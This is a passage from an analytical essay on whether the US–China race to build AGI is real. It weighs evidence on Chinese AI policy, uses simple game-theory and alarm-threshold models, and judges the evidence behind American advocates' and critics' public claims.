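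Hanania was confident that more Americans than Chinese would read him, but he thought this was a poor safeguard. If American policymakers came to treat AI as mainly a security question, China might follow them even if no official in Beijing read the manuscript. He thought it would be bad for China to follow, whether or not AI is easy to control. Without a serious rival, America could slow down alone if AI is hard to control, or enjoy the benefits without a dangerous competition if it is easy.

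Hanania gave examples of China adopting foreign ideas, including communism and the one-child policy, which he traced to Western alarm about population growth. He also noted that China had not rushed into human genetic engineering and had imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for creating a gene-edited baby. These examples show that China sometimes follows ideas from abroad, but Hanania chose them to fit his case. China's leaders had called AI a new focus of international competition seven years before *Situational Awareness*, so at least part of the government was already paying attention. Hanania recommended that American labs improve their security quietly. Aschenbrenner could have asked for that without publicly calling for the US to win.

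Talk of a race can do harm even if China takes no notice of it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they named included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. Arbel and Tokson report that a tech lobbyist later cited the race with China to argue against leaving AI rules to individual American states. Such an argument could persuade a legislator to drop a useful safety rule even if China was not racing.

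Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's ambitions. In a later passage, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the story of a US–China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" and said that the real race to AGI was mainly between American companies. If his later view is right, the reporting defence is much weaker, but the distinction between the harms of talk and the harms of a race doesn't depend on it.

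### When a text changes the choice

A small model shows when a warning about a rival could start a race. Two countries each choose whether to race to AGI or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs for one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both countries do best if both hold back, but each would rather race than hold back alone. Let *p* be the probability our leaders assign to the rival holding back. The expected payoff is then 4*p* for holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is better only if *p* is greater than 2/3.

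Suppose our leaders start with *p* at 0.7. They expect 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing, so they hold back. Then they read an alarming essay about the rival and lower *p* to 0.6. They expect 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so they race. If the rival's leaders go through the same change, the essay's prediction comes true because people believed it. Both countries race, and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had if both had held back.

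The same essay would change nothing if it lowered *p* from 0.9 to 0.8, or from 0.5 to 0.4. It might also be right. If the rival is going to race, believing the essay keeps readers from holding back alone, which is the worst outcome in the table. The model shows why the accuracy of alarming essays matters so much when leaders are close to the threshold, but it doesn't show that such essays are wrong.

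In a prisoner's dilemma, the warning makes no difference. Swapping the 4 and the 3 produces this game, because racing alone then scores higher than mutual restraint. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so no change in *p* can affect the choice. Advocates who think the real world is like this can say that their texts did not cause the race, but they also have to admit that better news about China would not change their advice.

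Texts can also change the payoffs readers expect. If leaders come to believe that winning alone would give them a decisive strategic advantage worth 5, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and they will race even if they trust their rival completely. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War may therefore do more to push readers towards racing than anything he wrote about Beijing. His warnings about a close race have the opposite effect. If those warnings persuade leaders that mutual racing is worth only 1, holding back becomes the better choice once *p* is above 1/2.

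### Signs of promotion

The clearest sign that someone is promoting a race is a call to act. When the call is less explicit, three other signs can help. Claims that a race is inevitable make restraint seem pointless, and leaving out alternatives makes racing look like the only option. The audience also matters, because a forecast is more likely to work as a request when the reader controls a budget. None of these three is enough alone. A historian might think a war was inevitable without wanting it, and experts often brief Congress without recommending anything.

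Aschenbrenner's sentence "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", which GideonF quotes, plainly promotes a race, although it does not say that one is inevitable. It contains a call to act and offers no alternative to winning. Aschenbrenner hoped for American readers and wanted their government to act. Elsewhere he discussed a treaty and gave reasons for rejecting it, but GideonF complains that Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause with little more than the remark that it was "clearly not the way".

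*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a set of expert papers from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the race more neutrally. Its summary, as posted by the local disarmament group Salisbury CND, says that the race between the leading AI powers "is likely to intensify amid broader U.S.-China strategic competition". This sentence doesn't urge anyone to win, and "likely" leaves room for another outcome. The summary also mentions new forms of governance, including an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. The sentence isn't promotion just because its intended audience may well include policymakers.

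The forecast that the race may intensify takes for granted that there is a race. A reader can doubt the forecast without asking whether the race exists. "Competition in AI may intensify" would have made the same prediction without that assumption. The wording did not promote a race, but it may have made the idea a little more familiar.

### Critics who repeat the phrase

Critics of an AI arms race often repeat the idea themselves. In 2019, the Center for a New American Security published *Killer Apps*, an article warning that the "AI arms race" narrative was mistaken and created new risks. Its subtitle was *The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race*. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, was subtitled *The Race That Isn't One* but described AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. Salisbury CND presumably did not want to promote an arms race when it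 reposted the sentence saying that one was intensifying.

Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words about AI from politicians, officials, companies, campaigners, academics and the public in the EU, the UK and the US. Four framings of AI dominated the sample, one of which combined a journey with a race. Stone concluded that industry chose its framing deliberately, while campaigners for safer and fairer AI did not, and that the public often ended up with industry's view of the world. This makes it plausible that critics help spread the language of a race, but finding the same language in many places doesn't show who got it from whom.

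In an assurance game, critics may promote a race if they make readers less confident that the other side will hold back. A critic who gives good evidence that China is not racing to AGI makes readers more confident, even if they use the word "race" often. A critic who says the race will end in disaster, but never questions whether China has joined it, may make readers less confident. The prospect of disaster is a reason to hold back, but some readers may mainly conclude that China is already racing. Critics can reduce this risk by saying which competition they mean and whether they think it exists. If they doubt that China is racing, they should say so before they describe how badly a race could end.

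## Is China racing to build AGI?

The sentence "China is racing to build AGI" can mean at least five things: that China wants to lead the world in AI, that Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, that the Chinese state wants AGI, that the state wants it first so that it can dominate its rivals, or that the state is running a crash programme to build it. There is overwhelming public evidence that China wants to lead, but almost no public evidence of a crash programme. An advocate who proves that China wants to lead in AI can therefore leave an audience believing that the crash programme exists.

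The table grades the evidence at two dates. Four of the five best-known American calls for a race had appeared by late 2024, so the earlier grades help show what their writers could have found by checking. "Strong" means officials or company leaders have plainly stated the claim and their actions fit it. "Fair" means there is direct evidence for the claim, but it also allows a more modest reading. "Weak" means the claim rests mostly on inference, and "none" means ordinary industrial policy would explain all the public evidence equally well. A claim with a poor grade could still be true.

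| Claim | Late 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China wants to lead the world in AI | Strong | Strong |
| Chinese companies want to build AGI | Fair | Strong |
| The Chinese state wants AGI | Weak | Fair |
| The state wants AGI first, for dominance | Weak | Weak |
| The state is running a crash programme for AGI | None | None |

### Leading in AI

The State Council's 2017 plan leaves little doubt that China wants to lead in AI. Besides its goal for 2030, the plan set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) by 2030. China could meet those targets through sales of speech recognition and factory software, even if no one ever built AGI.

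American intelligence agencies judged in their public threat assessment of March 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A country could become the most influential AI power by selling good, cheap systems to everyone, without reaching AGI first.

Chinese plans for computing power have since grown. China Money Network's *China's Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026) describes a national target, and China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that China Mobile is building gigawatt-scale data-centre parks. Deng's *China, long seen as the world's factory* (2026) reports that the city of Beijing alone aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing in the second half of 2026.

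That is 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. In her paper for the USCC, Luong puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the two figures count operations in the same way, Beijing's new machines could repeat that training in about 116 days, running at full speed without interruption. But Deng links the expansion to a "token economy" (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write), which suggests that many of the machines will run existing models for customers rather than train new ones.

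### What Chinese companies want

Several Chinese companies say openly that they are pursuing AGI, and Transformer names the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as having said so. DeepSeek and Zhipu had said it by 2024, and in early 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. By September 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* listed Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence.

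Chinese AI companies' models make their ambition to build AGI credible. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models despite export controls on advanced chips. Luong found that a year later, Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined index of benchmarks. Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, compared with $4.81 for GPT-5.2. The best Chinese models with openly published weights are still some months behind the best American ones.

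How Chinese companies keep up with American ones is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on 20 November, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The finding comes from politicians who want tougher measures against China, not from an intelligence assessment. If it is right, Chinese companies can stay close to the front cheaply, but they would need to do more than copy their rivals to overtake them.

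Chinese companies have also spent much less. Zhipu raised a total of about $2 billion from investors and its stock market flotation, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. This doesn't mean Chinese companies aren't serious. In a Johns Hopkins University debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek's chief executive may well want AGI as much as his American competitors do.

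Chinese researchers also differ on what they mean by AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, both argue that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Zhu also doubts that building ever-larger language models will produce AGI. An American analyst who looked only for giant language models could miss some Chinese work on AGI, and might also mistake a robotics project for a bid to build superintelligence.

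### What the state wants

Much of the confusion about the Chinese government comes from translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) can be translated as "artificial general intelligence", but Transformer points out that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is a more direct translation. In Chinese, the word for "general" comes before "artificial". This is the "general AI" that Luong distinguished from the USCC's AGI, and Chinese documents don't equate it with human intelligence.

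In April 2023, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to its risks. Translated as "artificial general intelligence", the phrase can read as a decision to pursue machines that rival human minds. A Chinese official could just as naturally have taken it to mean systems like ChatGPT, which had come out five months earlier and could already do many different jobs. The statement was therefore weak evidence that the state wanted AGI, though it was the best available in late 2024.

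Two later documents point in somewhat different directions. In August 2025, the State Council published its AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, public services and government, and according to Transformer it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government has not committed to a particular approach, but the government could still want AGI without having decided how to build it. Because the line appears in the country's main planning document, the evidence that the state wants AGI has improved from weak to fair, though the Chinese term is as ambiguous as before.

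Specialists mostly say the Chinese government has priorities other than building AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They saw today's methods as a promising step that would probably not be enough. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's chief economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In the academic literature, *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) finds labels such as "frugal innovation" and "self-reliance".

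More recent material fits this picture. *2026: Preventing AI Doomsday?* (Cowhig, 2026), a September post on a blog of translations from Chinese, described China's leaders as wondering how AI might help build a country guided by Xi Jinping Thought. Cowhig also dismissed American talk of an AI doomsday as a distraction, so he is not neutral about which Chinese texts matter. Still, he had recently translated official writing on state security and on keeping training data ideologically pure, and a party with those worries may see very powerful AI as a threat to its control as well as a prize.

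### First, and for dominance

The claim that China wants to build AGI first to gain dominance needs evidence that its leaders expect whoever builds it first to gain a decisive advantage, and that they want China to be first. The State Council's 2017 remark about international competition and the Chinese military's AI contracts do not show this, because governments compete over many technologies, and militaries buy most of them, without expecting global dominance as a result.

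The openness of Chinese AI labs is evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. Most leading Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them, including American companies and the US military. Luong counts 337 open Chinese models by 2025, up from 32 in 2022. A government that expected whoever built AGI first to dominate the world would have good reason to stop its best labs from publishing their weights. Rendall and colleagues also note that neither China nor the United States yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

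Luong's *Two Loops* gives another reason for the openness. When a lab releases a model, other developers adapt it, and the lab and its competitors can build on their improvements. By the end of 2025, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Cheap open models also spread into factories, where they produce data that developers can use to make better models. At one factory in Guangdong, AI trained on camera footage cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved over a million yuan a year. The models used for such work are often small and don't need the most advanced chips, so American export controls do little to limit their use.

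If Luong is right, China hopes to win by having its AI used everywhere, which could still worry Americans. The House Homeland Security Committee calls the release of open models a deliberate strategy to expand global dependence on China, backed by state policy and capital, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment. The committee may be right, but wanting foreigners to depend on Chinese software doesn't necessarily mean that China is trying to build superintelligence first.

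One piece of evidence fits a race for dominance better. Reuters reported that China had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. The advice shows that officials consider these people valuable. But officials could have given the same advice to the designers of a new chip or battery, so it is only weak evidence of a race to build AGI.

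### A crash programme

A crash programme would need a great deal of money, many advanced chips, and someone to direct them toward a single goal. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion. Another estimate of Chinese spending was $98 billion. In 2026, the American companies were forecast to spend more than $400 billion, with no growth in spending by the Chinese companies.

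The gap in training was even larger. Training Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation as training Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run of 2025 in Luong's comparison. Chinese engineers have achieved impressive results with less computation, but a state determined to build AGI above all else would presumably try to give them more.

Transformer considers centralised computing power necessary for any serious state effort to build AGI at scale, yet found no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise it. Some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by up to half. But data centres in those regions used only 20–30% of their capacity, according to Luong. This looks more like local governments competing for investment than a national effort short of computing power.

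Two announcements that could suggest China is racing to build AGI have broader stated aims. One was a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* attributes it to the Chinese government and traces it to the state-owned Bank of China. The sum is large, but it is meant for an entire industry. In July 2026, officials and engineers also presented a plan to join China's computing resources into a single national grid. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), the work will take decades and is meant to make AI computing as easy to use as a light switch. Such a grid might one day help a government commandeer computing power, but for now its designers want to share the machines among many users rather than reserve them for one, as a crash programme would.

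Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". Eight years later, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a major investment in such a project.

### "The most dangerous fiction"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he doesn't think China is trying to win this one.

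In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he accepts that AI might at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely and turn it into lasting global power. But he complains that Americans have attributed this belief to a Chinese government that shows little sign of holding it. He and Loke also wrote in The Wire China that AI competition between the two countries was inevitable for now.

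The evidence supports his claim if he means a race to superintelligence for dominance. It would not support the broader claim that Americans invented the competition over AI, since China's State Council announced that it wanted China to lead. He also goes beyond the evidence in saying who "constructed" the story. Even if nearly everyone who tells it is American, some of them may have honestly concluded this from what Chinese companies and officials said.

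Three of the sceptical sources are not independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the essay, co-wrote the article with Loke, and co-wrote the research paper on which Transformer based much of its history. Luong's paper is a better check because she works for the commission that asked Congress for a Manhattan Project, and she too describes a Chinese strategy built on wide use of AI. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, a former technology executive, takes a similar middle position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, where he calls the competition real but thinks the story of a decisive race to AGI needs closer examination.

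The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) disagrees. He sees two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement. Part of this disagreement is about what "racing" means. Two countries can be racing in Ferguson's sense if each is rushing to stay competitive and nobody is restraining them, even if only one is thinking about AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan describes Chinese developers as racing too, but towards efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical machines.

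### How the sceptics could be wrong

China could be hiding a programme. The Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese version probably would be too. The lack of public evidence is more reassuring if a secret programme would be likely to leave public traces. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 20% chance that one exists, and no traces have appeared. The estimate should fall to about 7% if such a programme would have a 70% chance of leaving traces, but only to about 17% if that chance were 20%.

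These numbers are invented, but a large programme would be hard to hide. It would need huge amounts of electricity and many of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies that lost those chips would notice. A small team planning such a programme would be much easier to conceal. American officials may also know more than they can publish. The House Homeland Security Committee's report has a classified annex, which could contain better evidence than the public part, but people outside government can't treat it as evidence until they know what it says.

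China could also be staying behind on purpose. Following a few months behind is much cheaper than leading, because the leader pays for the failed experiments. A government that wanted AGI might let American companies work out how to build it, copy what works and spend heavily only once success looked close. From outside, this strategy would look much like what China is doing in 2026. It would be a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use six months of an American lead for safety work, since a rival six months behind could catch up in that time. But American AI research could also advance so fast that China never closes the gap, and then the strategy would fail.

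The strongest reason for caution is that Chinese policy could change quickly. Luong leaves open whether China chose its approach or a shortage of chips forced it to adopt it. If the shortage forced it, better Chinese chips or looser American export controls could lead to a very different policy. The party has great power over companies that already want AGI, and the data centres it is building for ordinary uses could be used to train AI models instead. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is visibly racing now, but warn that it may feel compelled to race if the idea that a race is under way becomes widely accepted.

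All three possibilities are good reasons to keep watching China, but none is evidence that it was racing to AGI in 2024 or is doing so today. An analyst who took them seriously would look for labs that suddenly stopped publishing their weights, advanced chips going to a single project instead of many companies, and Chinese leaders who began to describe AI as something that one country will win. The USCC is also watching China's use of data and its bid to control every layer of AI "from wafer to weights", which are the subjects of the two chapters on China's technology ambitions in the *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November.

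## How much evidence should a public claim about a rival's aims rest on?

Nobody outside China's leadership could be sure in 2024 what it wanted from AGI, so American advocates had to decide how much evidence they needed before warning the public, and how certain to sound. Jacob Helberg, a USCC commissioner, sounded very certain. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story from the day the commission released its report, quoted him as saying, "China is racing towards AGI". Judging that remark requires a standard of evidence for claims about a rival's aims, and people who say there is no race should have to meet the same standard.

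### The duty to have evidence

Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) describes a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He doubts that it is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts. The ship sinks and everyone drowns. The shipowner sincerely believed the ship was safe, but Clifford blames him because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

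Clifford's second example is closer to the case of a race advocate. Some people on an island suspect a religious minority of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. They form a society and publish grave accusations. An official inquiry finds that the accused are innocent, and that the accusers could easily have discovered this themselves. Clifford thinks they would have been no less guilty if the accusations had been true. He concludes that believing anything on insufficient evidence is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone".

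Many philosophers think this goes too far. William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1897) that we want to believe truths as well as avoid errors. He compared people who care only about avoiding errors to a general who keeps his soldiers out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. But James was mainly defending people's right to take risks with their own beliefs when evidence can't settle a question, whereas an advocate who asks Congress to act on a belief takes the risk on everyone's behalf.

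Clifford didn't say how much evidence is sufficient. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the amount depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We need much stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject a claim, since they can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do.

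Heather Douglas replied in 2000 that researchers already run these risks when they interpret their evidence. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists disagreed about which slides of rat liver showed tumours. Pathologists who count every doubtful growth as cancer will miss few real dangers but raise more false alarms. Translators of Chinese policy face a similar choice when they decide whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

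### When an alarm is worth raising

Rudner's idea leads to a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a rival is racing, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real threat. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)F, because it does harm only if there is no race. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p*M. The alarm is worth raising when *p*M is greater than (1 − *p*)F, which is the same as

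*p* > F/(F + M).

If missing a threat is four times as bad as a false alarm, F is 1 and M is 4, so the threshold is 0.2. With the two values swapped, it is 0.8.

M should include only the harm that a warning could prevent. If a warning would prevent half of a loss of 4, M is 2 and the threshold rises to a third. F should include more than wasted money, since a false alarm about a race might start one. Chinese readers did hear about the commission's proposal, which the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2024) reported within nine days. But the experts in its story thought the report made Washington look weak and defensive, so they at least did not seem frightened.

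Much of the disagreement about AI is over F and M. Someone who fears permanent Chinese domination might set M at 50 times F, so even a 2% chance of a race justifies an alarm. Someone who thinks racing could end in human extinction might set F as high as M, which puts the threshold back at 0.5. Enormous stakes don't lower the threshold if they are similarly large on both sides.

### "Might" and "is"

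Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 25% chance that China is racing to AGI, and her threshold for raising the alarm is 20%. She should raise it, and she can honestly say, "China might be racing to AGI, and we shouldn't ignore it." But if she says "China is racing to AGI", she is stating as fact something she thinks is probably false.

Her choice of words matters because her listeners have their own thresholds. Watching Chinese labs more closely is cheap, so a senator might set F at 1 and M at 19, for a threshold of 5%. A crash programme to build AGI is expensive and dangerous, so the same senator might set F at 3 and M at 2, for a threshold of 60%. If she says there is a one in four chance of a race, the senator will vote for the monitoring but against the crash programme. The senator will vote for both if she says that China *is* racing and the senator believes her.

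Certainty matters in the study of threat inflation, the subject of a 2009 book edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer. Chaim Kaufmann (2004) looked for four signs of threat inflation in the case for invading Iraq. These were claims that go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, people assuming the worst on a series of unrelated questions, double standards about evidence, and circular arguments in which a rival's hostile aims are taken as proof that it has weapons and the weapons as proof of the aims.

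Iraq also shows how much a small change in wording can matter. American intelligence agencies produced a secret estimate of Iraq's weapons in October 2002 and a shorter version for the public. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public version left out phrases such as "we judge", so readers mistook the analysts' opinions for facts.

American intelligence analysts now have formal rules for expressing uncertainty. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, as revised in 2015, "unlikely" means a probability of 20–45%, "likely" means 55–80%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. Analysts may also give a confidence level, usually low, moderate or high, to describe how good the basis for the judgement is. They must not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

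An analyst in late 2024 might have written, "It is unlikely that China's leaders are racing to build AGI first. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the public evidence is mostly indirect." With a threshold of 20%, that would still justify raising the alarm. Labels like these let readers see how strong a claim is and ask what supports it, but they don't guarantee that the analysts are right. The 2002 estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, though Iraq had no stockpiles of either.

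### What the commission's report contains

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who was writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, read the commission's report on the day it came out. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in the recommendation that America race to build it. He found no evidence in the report for Helberg's claim. Helberg had not replied to his request for comment.

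The chapter on emerging technologies supports Lovely's point. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission devoted more than 25 pages of it to AI, covering chips, cloud computing, data, talent and military uses, but mentioned AGI only in the recommendation. The commissioners described China's record across key areas of AI as "mixed success". They did include some evidence that China was catching up, citing analysts who said that models from Baidu and Zhipu matched GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024. But this evidence of Chinese companies' abilities doesn't show whether the government wanted AGI.

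The chapter draws on a hearing that Helberg co-chaired in February 2024, USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Testimony there from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concentrated on investment and the commercial development of AI. Helberg was well placed to ask the witnesses whether China was trying to build AGI, but the chapter includes no evidence from them that it was.

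Lovely also found technical errors in what the commissioners wrote. They referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model", although it is a company. They also wrote that generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text", which doesn't make sense. These mistakes are a reason to doubt the commissioners' grasp of AI, but they could still be right about Beijing's aims.

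His complaint about the commissioners' definition of AGI is more important. A system that exactly equalled the best human experts would meet the first half of the definition, which requires it only to match humans, but not the second, which requires it to surpass them. It is hard to say what would count as evidence that China is racing to AGI if nobody has settled what AGI is.

The commissioners were more careful elsewhere in the chapter. They warned that their figures on Chinese military contracts were "only a dated snapshot" and that some Chinese claims about quantum technology were hard to confirm. They also never wrote that China was racing to AGI. Helberg said so in an interview, which gave the recommendation a reason that was not in the report.

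Interview remarks deserve some charity. The Reuters quotation has an ellipsis after "AGI", so Helberg may have given a reason that readers never saw. He may also have meant Chinese companies, some of which had said they wanted AGI. But he had just spoken of countries changing the global balance of power, and his commission was asking for a government programme, so most readers would have taken "China" to mean the state. On the public evidence, he should have said "might".

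Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* soon reported a stronger version of Helberg's claim. It said he had highlighted China's "rapid advancements in AGI", which implies that China was succeeding as well as trying. Helberg isn't to blame for that paraphrase, but his claim would have been harder to misread if it had included the word "might". Phib, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that Helberg's claim was true unless he had additional evidence. Phib did not oppose the commission's goal, and thought that, setting aside the risks of AI, the American government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognised that AGI was possible.

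### Secret evidence, late warnings and looser standards

Helberg may have had evidence that he couldn't share. The leaders of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission said in their letter to Congress that the commission had received classified briefings and would put some of what it learned in a classified annex where appropriate. Their examples of the topics included Taiwan's priorities and China's overhead surveillance. AI was not among them, but the list was not complete.

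Michael Kuiken's account makes it less likely that the commission had secret evidence of a Chinese race. Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the AGI programme, told Axios that he had argued for it by urging his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He would have needed this argument less if he had had secret proof. Other commissioners may still have known more than he did. In that case, Helberg could have said that he was relying on classified information, which would at least have told readers why they couldn't check his claim.

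Kuiken's argument also explains why the commissioners might not have wanted to wait for proof. If the first clear sign of a Chinese AGI programme is a finished AGI, a country that waits for proof will act too late. DeepSeek's R1, released two months after the report, supports part of his case, because it surprised many Americans by showing how good Chinese AI had become. Kuiken also wanted America to be the first mover, which could be a reason to start even if China hadn't.

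The threshold already allows for this worry, since M is larger when a missed threat would be more harmful. But a government could assume that any rival is about to surprise it in any technology, so it still needs some estimate of *p*. It also needs to consider F. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks to confront, but answered mainly that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese one. That answer doesn't address the possibility that America might race for no reason and lose control of the AGI it built.

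Another defence, which has some merit, is that essays and interviews need not meet the standard of an intelligence estimate. Essayists have no duty to attach a probability to every sentence, and public debate would suffer if nobody could speculate. Aschenbrenner speculated about an all-out Chinese effort, but he also wrote that he did not know the party's intentions, so an attentive reader could tell which parts were guesses. The defence is weaker for the commission, because Congress created it to investigate and to advise lawmakers. Helberg was speaking to a reporter about the commission's official report, so readers could reasonably assume that he had seen evidence they hadn't.

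### Critics who deny the race

Critics have to meet the same standard, but some make a much smaller claim. Lovely only had to read the commissioners' report to show that it gave no evidence for a Chinese race to AGI, but he would have needed to know a good deal about China to show that no such race existed. He wrote that he was not asserting that China was "definitively NOT rushing to build AGI".

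He was less careful in other places. He gave the number of endnotes in the whole report as 344, but the chapter on emerging technologies alone has 626. In his title, he says that China hawks "are manufacturing" an arms race, which is a claim about the effect of their words. But he published within hours of the report, before anyone could have known what effect the report would have.

Lovely later added a comment from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who summarised a podcast by Steve Hsu about his recent meetings with investors, researchers and officials in China. The summary includes the statement, "There is no race." Hsu had spent years predicting that Chinese science would overtake the West, so his report that he was unimpressed by China's interest in AGI is more credible. His impressions are good evidence about the mood among the people he met but much weaker evidence about what China's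 leaders had decided, because officials would be unlikely to tell a visiting podcaster about a secret programme.

Wrongly telling people not to worry can be harmful too. If missing a threat is four times as bad as a false alarm, readers should ignore the possibility of a race only if its probability is below 20%. A critic who is 70% sure that China isn't racing should therefore not tell them to relax, and one who is 85% sure should still say "probably". Anyone who had followed Chinese policy in 2024 could have defended the sentence "China has shown no public sign of a crash programme for AGI". It is less memorable than "There is no race", but it would still be true if a secret programme later came to light.

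## Was calling for a race justified?

If racing to AGI was the best policy available in 2024, advocates did nothing wrong by recommending it, even if they helped start a race. They could still be to blame for exaggerating the evidence about China. So it matters whether they were right about the policy and, if not, whether their mistake was reasonable.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind the policy they oppose:

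- It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- Every other country's security and prosperity depend heavily on which state that is.
- At least one rival is already racing to AGI or is likely to start.

If all four are true, a country that holds back may end up at the mercy of one that didn't. Many Americans would find that intolerable if the Chinese Communist Party won. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose racing, call the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, because a government with superintelligence would have enormous power to coerce and manipulate people.

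Advocates also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety work, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI by studying powerful systems than weak ones, and those systems may eventually do some of the research. In their view, a country with a comfortable lead could instead go fast now and use some of that lead to work on safety near the end of the race.

Another advocate, Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, shared Aschenbrenner's doubt that a treaty could work as it had with nuclear weapons. Ash, whom the forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that making a superintelligence and "firing" it would be the same act. If a rival cheated and managed to control the superintelligence it built, a country that had kept to the treaty would have nothing to retaliate with.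 Someone could accept this argument without wishing China any harm.

### Would winning be worth it?

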